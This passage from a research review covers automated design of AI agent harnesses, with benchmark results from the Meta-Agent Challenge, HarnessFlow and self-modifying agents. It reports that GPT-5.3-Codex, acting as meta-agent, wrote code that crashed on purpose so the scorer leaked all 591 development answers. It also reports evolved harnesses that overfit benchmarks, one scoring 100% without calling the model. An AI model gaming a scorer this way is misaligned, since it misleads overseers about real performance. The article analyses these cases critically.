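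The search couldn't add tools, loops or test runs, so this isn't a fair trial of AFlow on repositories. The result does suggest that rewording the instructions of a fixed pipeline gains very little. Of the 6,000 runs in the researchers' grid of policies and problems, 1,565 ended in an error, so fixing the infrastructure might have helped more than any rewording.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a general coding agent such as Claude Code, called the meta-agent, build a whole agent without a search algorithm. The meta-agent gets a Linux sandbox, a limited number of model calls and a scorer it can run on development problems. It must write a file, `agent.py`, whose `solve` method takes a list of problems and a time limit and returns the answers. A second container holds the answer key. When the time is up, the file runs on test problems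 the meta-agent has never seen.

The challenge has five versions. The meta-agent gets 12 hours for mathematics, science questions and LiveCodeBench, and 24 hours for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The SWE-bench version has 250 development problems and 250 test problems, mostly from different repositories. The Terminal-Bench version uses one benchmark for development and another for testing. In both of these versions, the finished agent calls Claude Haiku 4.5 no matter which model wrote it, so differences in score come from the program.

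The table shows average scores in percent over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. The first two rows are agents that people wrote.

| Who built the agent | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People (Terminus-2) | 63.7 (61.6–67.2) | 32.6 (31.5–34.8) |
| People (OpenHands) | 54.4 (53.6–55.2) | 28.5 (22.5–32.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9 (53.6–65.2) | 39.3 (36.0–42.7) |
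| GLM-5.1 | 47.6 (44.4–52.8) | 25.5 (23.6–27.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.3 (21.6–60.0) | 26.2 (23.6–30.3) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 32.3 (12.4–44.4) | 34.5 (31.5–37.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5 (6.8–50.0) | 18.3 (14.6–21.3) |

Across the five versions, only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and task beat the average of the best human-written agent. Opus 4.7 leads on Terminal-Bench by six of the 89 tasks. These models are at least a generation old as of December 2026, and going from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 added 16.6 points on SWE-bench, so a current model would probably do considerably better.

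The spread within a row matters as much to a builder as the average. GPT-5.4 wrote one agent that solved half the test problems and another that solved 7%. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above ten points, compared with at most 5.3 points for the human-written agents. A team that uses a meta-agent this way should run several sessions and keep the agent with the highest development score.

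### What separated strong runs from weak ones

Lu and colleagues extracted six measurements from the log of each run and compared them with the final score, after subtracting the average for that version of the challenge. Run length and the time between calls to the scorer predicted the score well, and both were greater in strong runs. The number of scorer calls and the time before the first one were weak predictors.

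Lu and colleagues conclude that good meta-agents think longer between calls. They may be right, but the gaps would also be longer if the tested agents did more work, because each scorer call would take longer. Run length and the gap between calls aren't independent either, because a longer run with the same number of calls has longer gaps.

The best agents for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were simple. Each is a single loop in which the worker picks a tool, sees the result and picks again. The best SWE-bench agent, written by Opus 4.7, wraps a few safeguards around that loop:

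- Before the first model call, it extracts names of classes and functions from the issue and searches the repository for them, so the worker starts with the relevant places in view.
- It refuses to edit test files.
- When the worker says it has finished, the program runs `git diff`, looks for an empty patch or a syntax error, and sends any problem back.

Opus 4.7's best Terminal-Bench agent has a tool that encodes a file's contents before writing them, because passing text through a shell often corrupts quotation marks and line breaks. Before accepting the final answer, the agent also asks the worker once to confirm that the files on disk meet every requirement.

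In weak runs, the meta-agent often stopped at a minimal working agent and never tried another design. In others, it committed early to a poor design and spent the remaining hours on small errors in it. Meta-agents and the programs they wrote also rarely kept track of the time left. Several programs scored zero because they held all their answers in memory until the end and lost them when time ran out. Writing each answer to disk as soon as it is ready avoids this.

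GPT-5.3-Codex, acting as the meta-agent on the science questions, wrote an agent that deliberately crashed with a question and its answer in the error message. The scorer returned the message, and the meta-agent repeated this until it had all 591 development questions and their answers. This didn't help on the test set. Even so, when a meta-agent gets error messages for debugging, the program under test should not receive the answer key.

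### Searching over whole harnesses

HarnessFlow keeps AFlow's loop but replaces the short Python function with the complete code of an agent. A coding agent edits one parent harness per round and can read the code, scores and logs of all earlier ones. The search draws the parent from the five best harnesses. Harness i has validation score q_i and d_i children, and its probability is

(1 − ε) · exp(q_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(q_j/τ) + ε · (1 + d_i)^(−α) / Σ_j (1 + d_j)^(−α)

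The first term favours high scores, as in AFlow. The second favours harnesses that the search has rarely edited, whereas AFlow's second term gives every candidate the same chance. Hong and colleagues set ε to 0.35 and α to 1. They tie τ to the standard error of the scores, so a lead smaller than the noise barely affects the choice. This scaling also avoids errors from mixing up percentages and fractions.

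With GPT-5.4 mini as the worker, the search raised the score on 200 held-out SWE-bench problems from 67.1% to 75.4%. OpenAI's hand-engineered Codex harness scored 68.7% with the same model, and Meta-Harness, an earlier method that rewrites harness code without a search tree, scored 68.8%. The winning sequence of edits added a tool for reading the repository's history, a fix for Python version problems, a search for named functions and classes, and a way to shrink very large patches. The history tool is worth checking before reuse, because a checkout that contains later commits may contain the fix.

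The gain also depends on the settings. The final harness scored 68.8% with only the first term of the formula and 68.3% with only the second. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the two terms complement each other. But each setting seems to rest on a single search, and two of the three searches gained less than two points on SWE-bench. Luck in which edits the coding agent proposed could explain much of the difference.

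### How much of the gain is real

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the gain of an evolved harness into three parts. They measure the contribution of extra computation by giving the original harness the same budget as the evolved one, for example by running it several times and voting. They measure overfitting as the drop in score when shortcuts that fit only the benchmark are removed from the evolved harness. The rest is an upper limit on real improvement. Across 21 settings with a significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. In the most extreme case, a harness for simulated household tasks reached 100% with a 503-line program that never called the model.

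Results were better on SWE-bench than on the other benchmarks. Meta-Harness raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 33.3 points on the search tasks, and 94% of that gain remained after both deductions. For two other Qwen models, the deductions left the whole gain (8.3 and 12.5 points) as possible real improvement, yet both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The gains are all multiples of 1/48, so the search probably used 48 tasks, which would make the 8.3-point gain four tasks. A third method, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both worker and meta-agent, gained nothing on SWE-bench.

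On Terminal-Bench, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used 45 of the 89 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the test. Averaged over three models, the original and evolved harnesses both scored 63.2% on the test. They suspect that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most tasks the models can solve. Their method did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, where letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Those games leave more room for improvement and return detailed feedback after every move.

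Some failures may be out of reach for any harness. In the travel-planning experiments of Tian and colleagues, a plan that never arrives scores zero, so the score is

S = r · q

where r is the share of runs that deliver a plan and q is the average score of the delivered plans. A harness that only prevents loops and timeouts raises r, and S can't then rise above q. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the search raised r from 59% to 88%, and the share of runs that got stuck in loops or used up their steps fell from 64% to 37%. But the share of runs that delivered a poor plan without any such trouble rose from 10% to 28%. For the 9-billion model it stayed at 25%, and it fell to between 5% and 7% only after the researchers trained the model's weights on successful runs.

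The formula also applies to repository bugs, if r is the share of runs that submit a patch and q is the share of patches that are correct. A builder can measure both before starting a search. If nearly every run submits a patch and most patches are wrong, removing loops won't help much. But Tian and colleagues tested small models on planning and web tasks, and a strong coding agent may have a different mix of failures.

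### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent can also be its own meta-agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, samples one, shows a reasoning model the log of a task the agent failed, and has the agent rewrite its own code to make the improvement the model proposes. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the published results. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, and SICA, a similar system, went from 17% to 53%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which picks parents by how well their descendants do, reached 56.7% on a set of 60 problems. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% on the same 60 problems, but with a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the scores don't show which method is better. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's logs on several tasks, or two agents' logs on one task, before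 each edit. With the same Qwen model, this raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

Feedback on failures may matter less than it seems. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed 145 edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. Only 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, whereas edits unrelated to the failure would have fixed about 16. A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. In simulations where edits helped and hurt equally on average, keeping the good ones still raised the best agent's score to about 51%, close to the real 50%. The improvement can still be real, but most of it may come from trying many edits and keeping the best ones.

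### What carries over from short functions

Execution-based checks still work better than a model's opinion. The best SWE-bench agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge can't run the hidden tests, but it inspects the actual patch before accepting that the worker has finished. A separate validation set also helps: when Ding and colleagues selected harnesses by validation score instead of search score, the held-out score on SWE-bench rose by an average of 8.5 points. Simple programs also perform well at both scales.

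AFlow's operators don't carry over to repository and terminal tasks, because the worker now does steps such as drafting, choosing and repairing inside its own loop. Tools and the handling of long conversations matter more. Feedback is also scarcer, since each score takes hours and a failed run leaves a log of dozens of turns, any of which could have caused the failure.

Repeated attempts seem to help more on repository and terminal tasks than on short functions. Voting barely changed the MBPP score, but with GPT-5 it added 13 points on SWE-Bench Lite, perhaps because long runs vary more and so are less likely to share a mistake. On Terminal-Bench, when no method could use the grading tests, harness evolution averaged 67.4%, about five points less than having the model choose the best of five attempts on a similar budget.

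A builder should therefore try repeated attempts at each task before paying for a search. At ten cents a run, the $800 for a HarnessFlow search would buy four extra attempts on each of 2,000 tasks. With more tasks than that, the search could be cheaper, provided its gain holds on the builder's own repositories.
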